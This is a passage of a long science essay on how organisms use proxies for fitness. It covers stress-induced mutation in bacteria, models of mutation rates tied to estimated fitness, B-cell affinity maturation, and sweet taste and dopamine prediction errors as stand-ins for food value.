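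Researchers have identified 93 genes that *E. coli* needs for this kind of mutation during starvation. More than half help sense stress or pass on the signal. At least 31 help activate the general stress response, and most of those code for proteins involved in metabolism, so the cell may detect starvation through changes in its energy supply.

The mutations are most common within a thousand DNA letters of the break and fall to near the normal rate about 60,000 letters away. Breaks may be more frequent in active genes. In another starving bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, a gene mutates more when it is more active. If the active genes are the ones that matter in the present environment, this could make useful mutations somewhat more common. This targeting is much looser than in B cells, the immune cells that concentrate mutations in their antibody genes, and it gives no reason to expect that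 a mutation in an active gene will improve that gene.

Estimates of how much stress raises the mutation rate vary widely, partly because the usual calculation assumes that no cells die. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer (2018), in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress*, explain that when cells do die, this assumption leads experimenters to overestimate the mutation rate per division. If there are 0.8 deaths for every division, the population needs five divisions to gain one cell. An experimenter who counts only the survivors will miss four of those divisions and attribute the mutations from all five to one.

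Frenoy and Bonhoeffer measured deaths in *E. coli* exposed to antimicrobials at doses too low to stop the population from growing. The antibiotic norfloxacin appeared to raise the mutation rate 14-fold, but the increase fell to 6-fold once they accounted for deaths. For another antibiotic, kanamycin, the increase disappeared. The correction made less difference for hydrogen peroxide, where they detected deaths only after growth had slowed. So stress can raise the mutation rate considerably, but not every reported increase is real.

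### A mutation rate that falls as estimated fitness rises

The theorist J. H. van Hateren has turned the idea into a general model of how organisms could use an internal estimate of their own fitness. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), each simulated organism has one inherited trait, h, and the environment has a best value for that trait, E, which drifts unpredictably. An organism's true fitness, in offspring per lifetime, is:

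fitness = 3 × exp(−(h − E)² / 50) × exp(−N / 10,000)

The first exponential shrinks as the trait moves away from the best value. The second shrinks as the total number of organisms, N, rises and resources run short. An organism's fitness therefore changes from moment to moment even if the organism stays the same.

The organism also makes an estimate of its fitness, and this controls how much its offspring's trait tends to differ from its own:

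typical size of mutation = 3.6 / (estimated fitness + 0.1)

Van Hateren uses "mutation rate" to mean the standard deviation of the change in the trait. An organism with an estimated fitness of 1.7 has a typical mutation size of 2. If the estimate drops to 0.5, the size rises to 6, and at an estimate of zero it is 36. The offspring's new trait then affects its fitness and its estimate of that fitness, which sets the size of the next mutation.

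The average change is always zero, so upward and downward mutations are equally likely. If one organism's trait is 5 above the best value and another's is 5 below, both have about 61% of the maximum fitness and make the same estimate, but the trait needs to decrease in the first lineage and increase in the second. A low estimate is therefore a reason to change, but it doesn't indicate which change would help. Stochastic tuning can find a direction only because each gene also keeps a record of its last change.

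In the simulation, van Hateren assumes that organisms can estimate their fitness by observing both their own trait and the environment. This fits poorly with the argument, because an organism that knew both would also know which way to change its trait. A real bacterium still couldn't make much use of this knowledge, since it would need to work out which change in its DNA would produce the desired trait, and then make that change.

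A line of descent can spend most of its time in good states without any directed mutation. Suppose a line is in one of two states, good or poor, and any mutation moves it to the other. If it has a fixed 2% chance of mutating in each generation, it stays in each state for 50 generations on average. At a fixed 20%, it stays for five. Either way, it spends half its time in the poor state. But if the chance is 2% in the good state and 20% in the poor one, the line stays for an average of 50 generations in the good state and five in the poor one, so it spends 50/55, or about 91%, of its time in the good state.

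The signal doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong in a random 20% of generations, the line still spends about 75% of its time in the good state, though the advantage disappears if it is wrong half the time. The rarity of useful mutations is a bigger problem. If only one in a hundred of the mutations in the poor state leads to the good one, the line spends just 9% of its time in the good state, compared with 1% at any fixed rate. Most of the improvement then has to come from natural selection. Van Hateren also relies on selection, because a line that finds a good state can multiply exponentially, which makes up for the many that fail.

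To find out whether such a mechanism could evolve, he ran 100 competitions between a population that used the rule and one with a fixed mutation size. The two populations shared the same limited resources. The fixed size ranged from 0.5 to 3.5, and values near 2 were about the best for a population without the rule. The population that adjusted its mutations did better every time. The relative numbers of the fixed-size population fluctuated but were generally lower after 600 lifetimes than after 300, and it was heading toward extinction.

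The signal would work in much the same way if it tracked something irrelevant. Van Hateren describes organisms whose mutation rate depends on a slight difference in body size that has no effect on fitness. The population still builds up at the sizes with low mutation rates, because lineages leave those sizes more slowly. He expects outer selection to remove these organisms, because others that put no resources into an irrelevant signal would outcompete them.

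### When mutating more pays off

*Stress-Induced Mutagenesis and Complex Adaptation* (Ram and Hadany, 2014) models a harder problem, in which a population has to pass through a less fit state to reach a fitter one. The adaptation requires two mutations. A bacterium with neither has a fitness of 1. Either mutation alone lowers this to 1 − s, but both together raise it to 1 + sH, where H is greater than 1.

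They compared a normal mutation rate with two ways of raising it. Either every cell mutates τ times as often, or only cells with a fitness below 1 do. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per genome each time a cell reproduces. When mutation is weak compared with selection, the speed of adaptation relative to normal is approximately:

all cells mutate more: τ² × (1 − τU/s)

only stressed cells mutate more: τ × (1 − τU)

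If every cell mutates more, each of the two required mutations becomes τ times as likely, so the pair becomes τ² times as likely. If only stressed cells mutate more, the first mutation occurs in a healthy cell at the normal rate. That cell's descendants are less fit, so they mutate faster and are more likely to acquire the second mutation. Ram and Hadany's theory applies to populations large enough to contain some single mutants but not so large that double mutants already exist.

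Raising the mutation rate only in stressed cells gives slower adaptation than raising it in all cells by the same factor τ, but it avoids most of the loss in average fitness. In one example, the population could adapt about 96 times faster than normal if all its cells mutated 10 times as often, or if only its stressed cells mutated 96 times as often. Raising the rate in all cells lowered average fitness in a stable environment from 0.9996 to 0.996, because the healthiest cells produced more damaged offspring. Raising it only in stressed cells didn't lower average fitness, because the healthiest cells kept mutating at the normal rate. But a 96-fold increase is at the top of the range that Ram and Hadany consider realistic for *E. coli*.

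An antibiotic or an immune attack can put the whole population under stress at once. Both mutations then become more likely, so the population adapts about as fast as when every cell always mutates more. It adapts slightly faster because the successful double mutant is no longer under stress and so produces fewer damaged offspring. With a tenfold increase in mutation, this makes the double mutant 3.6% more likely to take over the population.

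On these figures, a sixfold increase in mutation rate, like the one under norfloxacin, would make adaptation about 35 times faster. However, the model keeps the population at a constant size. In Frenoy and Bonhoeffer's experiments, norfloxacin shrank the population so much that it contained less genetic diversity despite the higher mutation rate. Kanamycin also reduced diversity, but hydrogen peroxide strongly increased it. The benefit of a higher mutation rate therefore depends on what else the stress does to the population.

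A strategy that helps the population might still fail to spread, because selection also acts on the individuals within it. Bacteria mostly reproduce by copying their whole genome, so a gene that raises mutation under stress stays with any useful mutation it helps to produce, and the two can spread together. In Ram and Hadany's models, selection favoured such a gene over genes that kept the mutation rate normal or permanently high. They expect a smaller advantage in species that exchange genes, as sexual ones do. Lukačišinová, Novak and Paixão (2017), in *Stress-induced mutagenesis*, found that selection can maintain stress-induced mutation if a population faces a variety of stresses.

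### Strategy or side effect

These models show that stress-induced mutation could be an adaptation, but it may have a simpler explanation. Stress might damage DNA directly, or the repair that keeps the cell alive might introduce errors. *Shifting gears* (2011) argues that a stressed organism can't keep its genetic information safe. If so, the type of stress shouldn't matter, and combining several stresses should increase mutation further.

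In *Stress-induced mutation via DNA breaks in Escherichia coli*, Rosenberg, Shee and colleagues (2012) emphasise that these mechanisms produce mutations specifically when cells are poorly adapted to their environment. The strongest evidence that the cell regulates the process is that when researchers artificially turned on the general stress response, repair became error-prone even though the cells were not starving. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg add that other bacteria raise their mutation rates by somewhat different mechanisms, which suggests that the ability evolved several times.

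Direct damage therefore can't be the whole explanation in *E. coli*, since the same kind of break is repaired accurately in one state and inaccurately in another. The evidence is weaker against the explanation that error-prone repair is an emergency measure that uses few resources. Cells could have evolved to switch to a less accurate method under stress because it helped them survive, with the extra mutations as a harmful side effect. Ram and Hadany propose measuring how quickly bacteria adapt with and without the regulation. That would show whether the extra mutations help, but not whether selection favoured the mechanism for that reason.

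The answer matters for van Hateren's theory because he relies on selection to keep an organism's estimate close to its true fitness. His simulations assume this by making the two identical. He got similar results when he introduced errors, such as a 10% error in the maximum fitness, but these are mild compared with the errors he expects in nature. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), he accepts that an estimate can miss important factors or include irrelevant ones. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) adds that the drawbacks of a better estimate may outweigh its benefits. Van Hateren calls his simulation a toy model, yet he builds accounts of purpose on it and, in *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness* (2014), of consciousness.

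The word "estimate" may also be only an observer's way of describing chemical reactions. Van Hateren uses it in the statistical sense of a variable that approximates another variable, without implying that the organism intends anything. He thinks that in most organisms the estimate is distributed throughout the body's processes rather than being a single substance or measurement. This makes the claim hard to test, because almost any useful response to the environment could count as part of the estimate.

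The experiments that artificially turned on the general stress response in *E. coli* show that the cell's mutation rate depends on an internal signal, which can fail to match the cell's actual circumstances. It is less clear that this signal approximates overall fitness, since the results would be the same if the cell had separate detectors for starvation, cold, acid and a few other dangers that often killed its ancestors.

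## B cells: choosing mutations by how well they bind

Stressed bacteria target their extra mutations only loosely, whereas B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, concentrate theirs in the antibody genes. These genes mutate at a very high rate, and the body tests the resulting antibodies within about a day.

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular molecular shape. Its target, such as a protein on the surface of a flu virus, is called its antigen, and the patch where it attaches is called the epitope. Each B cell carries its own antibody on its surface as a receptor. Developing B cells shuffle segments of their antibody genes, which makes the body's receptors so varied that a few will bind at least weakly to almost any new germ.

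After an infection or vaccination, B cells that bind the antigen form germinal centres, which are clusters of up to a few thousand rapidly dividing cells in the lymph nodes and spleen. Over the following weeks, the cells' affinity (how strongly their receptors bind the antigen) increases, a process called affinity maturation. Sprumont and Bannard (2026) report in *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* that affinity often rises by a factor of tens or even hundreds within one to two weeks.

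The new mutations die with the animal, because B cells don't contribute to eggs or sperm. Offspring inherit only the machinery that produces and tests the mutations, so outer selection can improve that machinery.

### One cycle of mutation and testing

In the dark zone, one of the two parts of a germinal centre, B cells divide and an enzyme called AID damages their antibody genes, which leads to mutations. These genes gain about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per division. *Secondary mechanisms of diversification in the human antibody repertoire* puts this at roughly a million times the spontaneous rate in other genes. The regions that determine what an antibody binds total about 700 letters, so each daughter cell gets 0.7 new mutations in them on average.

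AID targets some sequences more often than others, but it doesn't favour changes that would improve binding. Sprumont and Bannard estimate that only 1 to 2% of the mutations raise affinity. About 15% lower it, and about 30% leave the cell with a receptor that is unstable or missing. Most cells in this last group die within hours, before they leave the dark zone. Nobody knows how a cell detects that it has lost its receptor.

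The survivors move to the light zone, where other cells hold antigen on their surfaces. A B cell attaches to the antigen with its receptors, pulls some of it off, digests it and displays the fragments. Helper T cells, another kind of immune cell, recognise the fragments and give the B cell signals that promote growth. A B cell that binds better tends to capture more antigen, display more fragments and get more help. The amount of help determines how many times the cell divides after it returns to the dark zone. Cells divide twice on average, but perhaps ten times after exceptionally strong help. In the standard account, a cell that gets too little help dies. The cycle takes about 24 hours.

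Wellcome's *How Germinal Centres Shape Serum Antibody Responses* (2025) notes that B cells have no direct means of measuring an improvement in affinity, and that competition for T cells does this for them. A model in *Repeated vaccination with homologous influenza hemagglutinin broadens human antibody responses* makes the competition explicit:

rate of selection = maximum rate × x / (1 + x)

x = (T cells ÷ competing B cells) × (antigen this cell captured ÷ average captured)

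Suppose there is one T cell for every ten B cells. For an average B cell, x is 0.1, and the rate of selection is 9% of the maximum. A cell that captures ten times as much antigen reaches 50%. If all its neighbours then improve tenfold, the same cell drops back to 9%, although its receptor hasn't changed. Capturing more antigen gives a smaller relative advantage when T cells are more plentiful. With one T cell per B cell, the average cell is at 50%, and a cell that captures ten times as much antigen reaches only 91%.

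The germinal centre therefore selects B cells by how much of the displayed antigen they capture compared with their neighbours, and how much T-cell help they receive as a result. This is a proxy for how well their antibodies would protect the animal from the pathogen, and so for the animal's fitness.

### A noisy contest that works on average

*Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* (DeWitt, Vora and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this contest picks out better receptors. The researchers engineered mice in which all the B cells in the germinal centres started with the same receptor, then sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. Separately, they made almost every possible single amino-acid change to the receptor and measured the effect of each. Only 3.6% of the changes at least doubled affinity, while 35.6% at least halved either the affinity or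 the amount of receptor on the cell surface.

Despite these odds, the median cell bound better than the original in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. By day 20, binding had typically improved about tenfold. When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same family trees without selection for affinity, binding fell to about a fifth of its original strength.

Selection of individual cells was much less reliable. The most successful cell in a germinal centre often had a lower affinity than its close relatives, but better binders had more descendants on average. A lineage with ten times its competitors' affinity roughly doubled in size relative to them each day, though this advantage faded once affinity had risen 100- to 1,000-fold. A weak bias repeated over thousands of cells was enough to raise affinity overall, much as a slight advantage can spread a trait through a population.

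Selection can only act on mutations that occur. In the germinal centres, how easily a change arose predicted its frequency much better than its effect on affinity did. Of the 104 changes that improved binding most, 64 required at least two mutations in the same three-letter unit of DNA, and fewer than 2% of the cells carried any of those 64.

### Copying a good cell without spoiling it

B cells that receive strong T-cell help divide several times without any test of affinity between divisions. If they mutated at the normal rate each time, a cell with an excellent receptor would leave mostly damaged descendants. Two studies published in *Nature* in 2025 found that these cells mutate less per division.

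In a 2025 study from Gabriel Victora's laboratory at Rockefeller University, *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, Pae, Schwan and colleagues examined 12 germinal centres that the descendants of a single B cell had largely taken over. On average, 32% of the cells sampled from the dominant family still had an unaltered copy of what was probably the founder's gene for one of the antibody's two chains. Only 21 of the team's 120,000 simulations with the usual mutation rate matched the share in the corresponding real germinal centre.

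They then forced a small, marked group of B cells to divide. They used an antibody to deliver extra protein to these cells by a route that bypassed their receptors, so T cells gave them strong help however well they bound. Untreated cells gained 0.67 mutations per daughter cell, close to the expected rate, but treated cells gained only 0.12. In the treated cells, mutation stopped completely for the first 48 hours and resumed as the burst of division ended. Pae and colleagues traced this to a pause after cell division in which most mutations occur. Rapidly dividing cells skip the pause until their last division.

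Over a long burst of divisions, a lower mutation rate lets many more descendants keep the founder's affinity. Suppose a good cell divides ten times, leaving 1,024 descendants, and that 45% of mutations are harmful, as in Sprumont and Bannard's estimates. At 0.67 mutations per division, each descendant's line accumulates an average of 0.67 × 10 × 0.45, or about 3.0, harmful mutations. Ignoring the rare improvements, e⁻³·⁰, or 5%, of descendants have no harmful mutations, so about 50 keep the founder's affinity. At 0.12 per division, the average falls to 0.54, and 58% of descendants, or about 600, keep it. If the cells mutated only once, at the normal rate after the final division, about 760 would keep it.

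The other study, by Julia Merkenschlager and colleagues, came from Michel Nussenzweig's laboratory, also at Rockefeller. Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines* explains that the team immunised mice with model antigens and part of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, and combined single-cell RNA sequencing with simulations. High-affinity B cells divided more often but gained fewer mutations per division, because T-cell help had shortened the phase of the cell cycle in which mutation happens. In effect, these cells follow van Hateren's rule that variation should fall as estimated fitness rises, with T-cell help as the estimate.

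Delaying mutation may also speed up improvement, even if the total number of mutations stays the same. In a model by Hou, Scheibner and Wingreen (*Optimizing Evolution Under Cyclic Selection*, 2026), a helpful mutation early in a burst produces many identical descendants, like the jackpots Luria and Delbrück found in bacteria. More of the other bursts must then produce no improvement. Mutations at the last division are spread more evenly, so each cycle has a better chance of producing at least one new improvement. The benefit appears when cells divide many times between tests.

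But B cells mutate less in response to T-cell help, which is an unreliable measure of any one cell's affinity. In the replayed germinal centres, the founders of the largest bursts averaged only around the 65th percentile for affinity. A mediocre cell that happens to get a lot of help will therefore be copied as faithfully as an excellent one.

### Strong binding to a useless part of a virus

The most protective antibodies usually neutralise a pathogen by blocking something it needs to do, such as entering a cell. An antibody that attaches to a part of a virus where it blocks nothing won't neutralise the virus, however tightly it binds. Sprumont and Bannard point out that B cells can't distinguish these parts from the ones where binding would neutralise the virus. Antigen in a germinal centre also breaks down over time, so some B cells get better at binding fragments that an intact virus may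 never expose.

The main check is to maintain many kinds of B cell. Some B cells leave the germinal centre and become plasma cells, which secrete antibodies. These antibodies cover the epitope they bind, which makes it harder for similar B cells to capture antigen and gives an advantage to B cells that bind elsewhere. When researchers killed plasma cells in mice, B cells specific for one flu epitope took up about twice as much of the germinal centres, while those for a structurally different epitope were unaffected. Competition is also local to each germinal centre. A mouse lymph node responding to an antigen contains perhaps 10 to 20 germinal centres, and a family of B cells that dominates one may do poorly in another.

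This feedback depends on how abundant the antibodies are and how well they bind, so the antibodies can cover a vulnerable part of a virus as easily as a part where binding gives no protection. The feedback increases the variety of antibodies, which raises the chance that some will protect, but it can't select for the ones that do.

### How strict is the contest?

In mice infected with flu, Bannard's group found germinal-centre cells whose affinities differed by a factor of hundreds or more. If only the strongest binders survived, a germinal centre would quickly lose this variety. The new plasma cells covered a similar range, and some came from B cells that bound about a thousand times more weakly than others in the same response.

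DeWitt and colleagues doubt that selection is so permissive. Most of the weak binders in their experiment were recent mutants with no descendants, which they argue selection hadn't removed yet. This is good evidence that selection is strict within a family of B cells. But the B cells in their germinal centres all started with the same receptor, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when unrelated families compete.

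Affinity predicts how much antigen a B cell can capture less well between families than within them. HIV's surface protein has three copies of one well-known epitope but room for only one antibody at another. A B cell that binds the first epitope can attach with several receptors at once, which may make up for weaker binding by each. Capture also depends on the angle of attachment and how well the bond withstands pulling. Webb and Linterman (2026), in *Highlights of 2025*, describe evidence that weak binders can also "piggy-back" on the T-cell help that high-affinity cells attract. Much of the apparent looseness of selection could therefore come from fairly strict competition over antigen capture, which laboratory tests of affinity measure only in part.

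Bannard's group has proposed a more radical explanation. They removed the molecules that B cells use to display antigen to T cells, and the B cells still began another round of division. T-cell help might therefore determine how much a B cell can grow, but not whether it continues to another round. A B cell that binds weakly could then survive a period with little help and have another chance to improve. Sprumont and Bannard acknowledge that this idea rests mainly on one study and isn't yet widely accepted.

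Selection for stronger binding also continues after the germinal centre. MacLean, Deimel and colleagues (2025), in *Affinity maturation of antibody responses is mediated by differential plasma cell proliferation*, found that high-affinity plasma cells became more common because they divided more, as low-affinity ones were no more likely to die. The body can therefore keep a varied set of B cells and still make more of the antibodies that bind best.

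Keeping B cells that bind weakly can be useful later. Some antibodies that neutralise many strains of HIV show no measurable binding to the virus's surface protein if researchers undo the mutations the antibodies acquired during affinity maturation. Strict selection for binding could have eliminated their ancestors early on. Zuo, Gautam and colleagues (2025) report in *Somatic hypermutation unlocks antibody specificities beyond the primary repertoire* that mutation can even let B cells bind targets that the original set of receptors didn't cover.

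### Binding to the body itself

A mutation that improves binding to a virus can also make a receptor stick to one of the body's own molecules. Many B cells have this tendency before they mutate. *Clonal redemption of B cells in cancer* reports that in humans, 55 to 75% of newly formed B cells are potentially self-reactive, as are 20% of mature B cells that have not yet met an antigen.

The need for T-cell help is one safeguard, because the helper T cells in a germinal centre recognise fragments of the foreign antigen, and a B cell that binds only the body's own molecules has none to display. *The germinal center antibody response in health and disease* notes that this protection has a gap, since a receptor may bind both. Such a cell can get help by binding the foreign antigen while its binding to the body's own molecules gets stronger.

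B cells can sometimes escape this problem by mutating. In an experiment in *Conformational diversity facilitates antibody mutation trajectories and discrimination between foreign and self-antigens*, mice produced a form of the egg-white protein lysozyme on their own cells, and researchers immunised them with a very similar foreign lysozyme. Self-reactive B cells entered the germinal centres and acquired three mutations that weakened binding to the mouse's own version and strengthened binding to the foreign one. The two proteins had almost the same shape, but only the foreign one had a small pocket.

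This works only if the germinal centre contains enough of the body's own molecule to put self-reactive B cells at a disadvantage. *Germinal Center vs Extrafollicular Responses in Systemic Autoimmunity* warns that B cells can stay reactive to the body's own molecules that are rare there. Some human B cells also lose affinity for the foreign antigen when mutations reduce their binding to the body's own molecules. In a simulation in *Suppressive might of a few*, such mutations weren't enough to control self-reactivity, and a small number of regulatory T cells helped.

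T cells can also kill germinal-centre B cells through a surface protein called Fas, though it is unclear how this singles out the self-reactive ones. Mice whose B cells lack Fas develop a disease like lupus, according to *B-cell tolerance and autoimmunity*. In people with lupus, antibodies attack material from the cell nucleus. Mutation has substantially raised the affinity of many of these antibodies, so affinity maturation has probably worked as usual but improved binding to the body's own molecules.

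### Responses tied to an earlier strain

A germinal centre tests receptors against the antigen it has now, but some of the resulting B cells survive for years as memory cells. When a related strain of a virus arrives, memory cells that still bind it can respond sooner than B cells that have never encountered the virus. This is usually an advantage, but it can be a handicap if the virus has changed at the epitopes where antibodies neutralise it, because the memory cells may then produce large amounts of antibody against parts where binding gives less protection. The epidemiologist Thomas Francis called this bias towards the first strain "original antigenic sin" in 1960, and immunologists now usually call it imprinting.

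The body is partly protected against imprinting because it doesn't reserve memory for the strongest binders. *B lymphocytes that enter the germinal center late* reports that latecomers tend to become memory cells for epitopes that attract fewer B cells, which leaves some protection if the virus changes the epitopes that attract more. Antibody feedback also helps because antibodies from an earlier infection can cover familiar epitopes and shift the competition to new ones.

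The same feedback can make imprinting worse. In mice, high-affinity B cells suppressed weaker competitors that bound the same epitope, and giving the mice matching antibodies before immunisation had the same effect. An old antibody that still binds a changed epitope but no longer neutralises the virus could therefore suppress new B cells whose descendants might have neutralised the virus at that epitope.

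Repeated exposure can also broaden the response. In the flu study behind the model of competition for T cells, repeated vaccination with the same viral protein broadened people's antibody responses to flu viruses that didn't match the vaccine. Feedback may be part of the reason, because once antibodies from the first doses cover the epitopes that B cells target most, B cells that bind elsewhere can capture more antigen. Some of those other epitopes may be the same in different strains.

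## Sweet taste as a stand-in for food value

Taste cells, like B cells, use binding as a proxy. When a mouse licks a ripe berry, sugar molecules attach to receptors on its tongue, and the mouse keeps eating. Sweetness stands in for the energy in the food, which in turn stands in for what the food adds to the mouse's fitness.

The mouse needs this proxy because it has to swallow or spit within a second or two, while digestion takes minutes to hours. If the food is poisonous, waiting to feel its effects could kill the mouse. Sweetness was a good clue where its ancestors lived because nearly everything that tasted sweet contained usable energy.

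The sweet receptor responds only to a molecule's shape. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compare it to a lock that sugar fits like a key. Aspartame also fits the human receptor, and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Rats have very little interest in aspartame, according to *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, though they like saccharin. Cats can't taste sugar because one of the two genes for their sweet receptor no longer works. Their ancestors ate meat, so losing the gene's function probably did them little harm.

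### Working for saccharin

In the 1940s, the American psychologist Clark Hull held that an act becomes a habit when it reduces a bodily need. On this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever again because the food made it less hungry, and the taste of the food becomes rewarding only because relief from hunger has often followed it.

Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this in 1950 with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Hungry rats drank it eagerly and learned which arm of a T-shaped maze led to it, although it left them as hungry as before. They kept working for it, whereas a reward acquired through association with food should fade once food stops following it. This weakens a possible defense of Hull, that sweetness had become rewarding because the rats had tasted it together with calories in their mother's milk.

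The reverse experiment also counted against Hull's theory. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes rats that could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs, without tasting it. In some studies they never learned to press. They did learn if each delivery came with a mouthful of saccharin, although saccharin alone was not enough in that set-up. In studies where rats did work for food they couldn't taste, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats also walked slowly to a place where milk would flow into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it.

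Hunger still matters, since food in the stomach and sweetness on the tongue were a stronger reward together than either was alone. But reducing a need is not necessary for reward, and often not enough. The rats were working largely for a taste that had accompanied the reduction of a need in their ancestors' lives.

### What the gut adds

An animal that judged food only by its taste, ignoring any illness that followed, could poison itself. In the 1950s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that rats later avoided saccharin-flavoured water if they had drunk it during exposure to radiation, which makes rats ill.

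In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a click each time the rats licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a drug and gave others electric shocks. When they later tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. In another experiment that year, Garcia's team found that rats learned to avoid a taste even when the injection that sickened them came up to 75 minutes after the drink. Thorndike had thought that a result must closely follow an act to affect learning, which was probably true for cats escaping from boxes.

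Rats can learn despite such a long delay partly because they have an inborn bias in credit assignment, connecting sickness with tastes rather than with sights and sounds. This bias usually identifies the right cause, but it can also produce an aversion to a harmless food. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein found in 1978 that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy tended to refuse it afterwards, although the drugs had caused the nausea.

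Signals from the gut can also make a food more attractive. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. At first, these mice didn't prefer sugar water to plain water. Over six half-hour sessions, the researchers alternately gave them water on one side of the cage and sugar water on the other. The mice later drank more from the sugar side, even when both bottles contained plain water. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had no such effect. Although the mice couldn't taste the sugar, it also raised levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a part of the brain involved in motivation.

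*Learning of food preferences* describes a 2020 experiment in which Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose for 48 hours between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. Glucose in the intestine activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, but the sweetener did not. The response disappeared when the researchers cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brain. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* adds that mice with these neurons silenced were still attracted to sweetness but never developed the preference for sugar, so the inborn liking and the learned preference depend on different circuits.

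The gut signal is also a proxy. It depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells lining the intestine. SGLT1 also carries some sugar-like molecules that the body can't burn, and Tan's mice came to prefer one of these to the sweetener, much as they had with glucose. Fructose provides energy but doesn't activate this pathway. That probably matters little in nature, because most fruit also contains glucose.

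Researchers still disagree about how the gut signals sugar to the brain. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the vagus nerve responded to both sugars and sweeteners in the intestine, so activity in the nerve isn't enough to tell them apart. The difference may lie in the messenger that the gut's sensor cells release, since blocking their glutamate signal to the nerve removed a learned preference for sugar over sucralose. In several other studies, animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even with the vagus nerve cut below the diaphragm, so the signal may have more than one route. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine quickly activated the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

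The gut's sugar signal does not always outweigh sweet taste. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports an experiment in which food-restricted rats chose between saccharin and glucose. After the first five days they preferred saccharin, even as the glucose concentration rose from 4% to 8%. Tan's mice could drink as much as they liked of a stronger solution, about 11% glucose, for two days. The gut signal may need a fairly large dose of sugar to outweigh a more intense sweetness.

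Old habits can also hide what an animal has learned about its needs. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes an experiment in which protein-deficient rats kept choosing sugar over casein, a milk protein, in a familiar test. In a new Y-shaped maze, the same rats quickly began choosing casein.

### When sweetness and calories don't match

An animal that often tastes sweetness without calories might stop treating sweetness as a sign of food. Aoyama and Nagano (2020), in *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, gave two groups of rats yogurt for three weeks, adding saccharin to one group's yogurt on some days. That group ate more of their ordinary food and gained more weight than the group given only plain yogurt. Rats may normally learn to feel full when they eat something sweet, and saccharin may have weakened that response.

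Experiments on people suggest that the body uses sweetness to prepare for the carbohydrate that usually follows. In 2017, Maria Veldhuizen, Dana Small and colleagues varied the sweetness of drinks with sucralose and their calories with maltodextrin, a nearly tasteless carbohydrate. A drink with fewer calories could produce a larger metabolic response and a greater increase in liking than one with more. The metabolic response was larger when sweetness and calories matched.

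Small's group reported in 2020 that healthy adults became less sensitive to insulin after seven drinks containing both sucralose and carbohydrate. Drinks with sucralose alone didn't have this effect. If a repeated mismatch between sweetness and calories were the whole explanation, sucralose alone should also have reduced insulin sensitivity, since it is sweet but provides no calories. The combination seems to matter, and nobody has fully explained why.

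A 2025 study from Kathleen Page's laboratory at the University of Southern California gave 75 adults a sucralose drink, a sugar drink and water on separate days. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water, so the missing calories alone could explain the extra hunger. However, sucralose increased blood flow in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite, compared with both other drinks. A recent review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, warns against extending the animal results too far. Those results show that sweetness and calories can reinforce behaviour separately, but not that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

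### Dopamine and surprise

Signals from the tongue and the gut both reach the brain's dopamine system, which helps turn them into habits. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, linked more closely to wanting something than to liking it, despite its reputation as a pleasure chemical.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their activity dipped at the moment when it was due. Dopamine therefore seemed to track the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A simple learning rule uses the error like this:

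prediction error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose a rat finds a lever that delivers sugar water worth 8 units of reward. The rat expects nothing at first, and its learning rate is one-half. The first drink produces an error of 8, which raises the expectation to 4. The next three drinks produce errors of 4, 2 and 1, which raise the expectation to 6, 7 and then 7.5. The expectation rises less each time because the rat's predictions are improving. If the lever then delivers plain water, worth nothing, the error is −7.5 and the expectation falls to 3.75.

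Some drugs interfere with this process directly. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, so the level rises even though the animal has found nothing of value. In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that such a drug creates a prediction error that persists however high the expectation rises. Suppose each dose produces an error of at least 2 and the learning rate is the same as before, so the expectation rises by at least 1 with every dose. By the ninth dose, it has passed 8, where the value of sugar levels off, and it keeps rising with each further dose. John and colleagues add that repeated use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and other activities lose some of their value.

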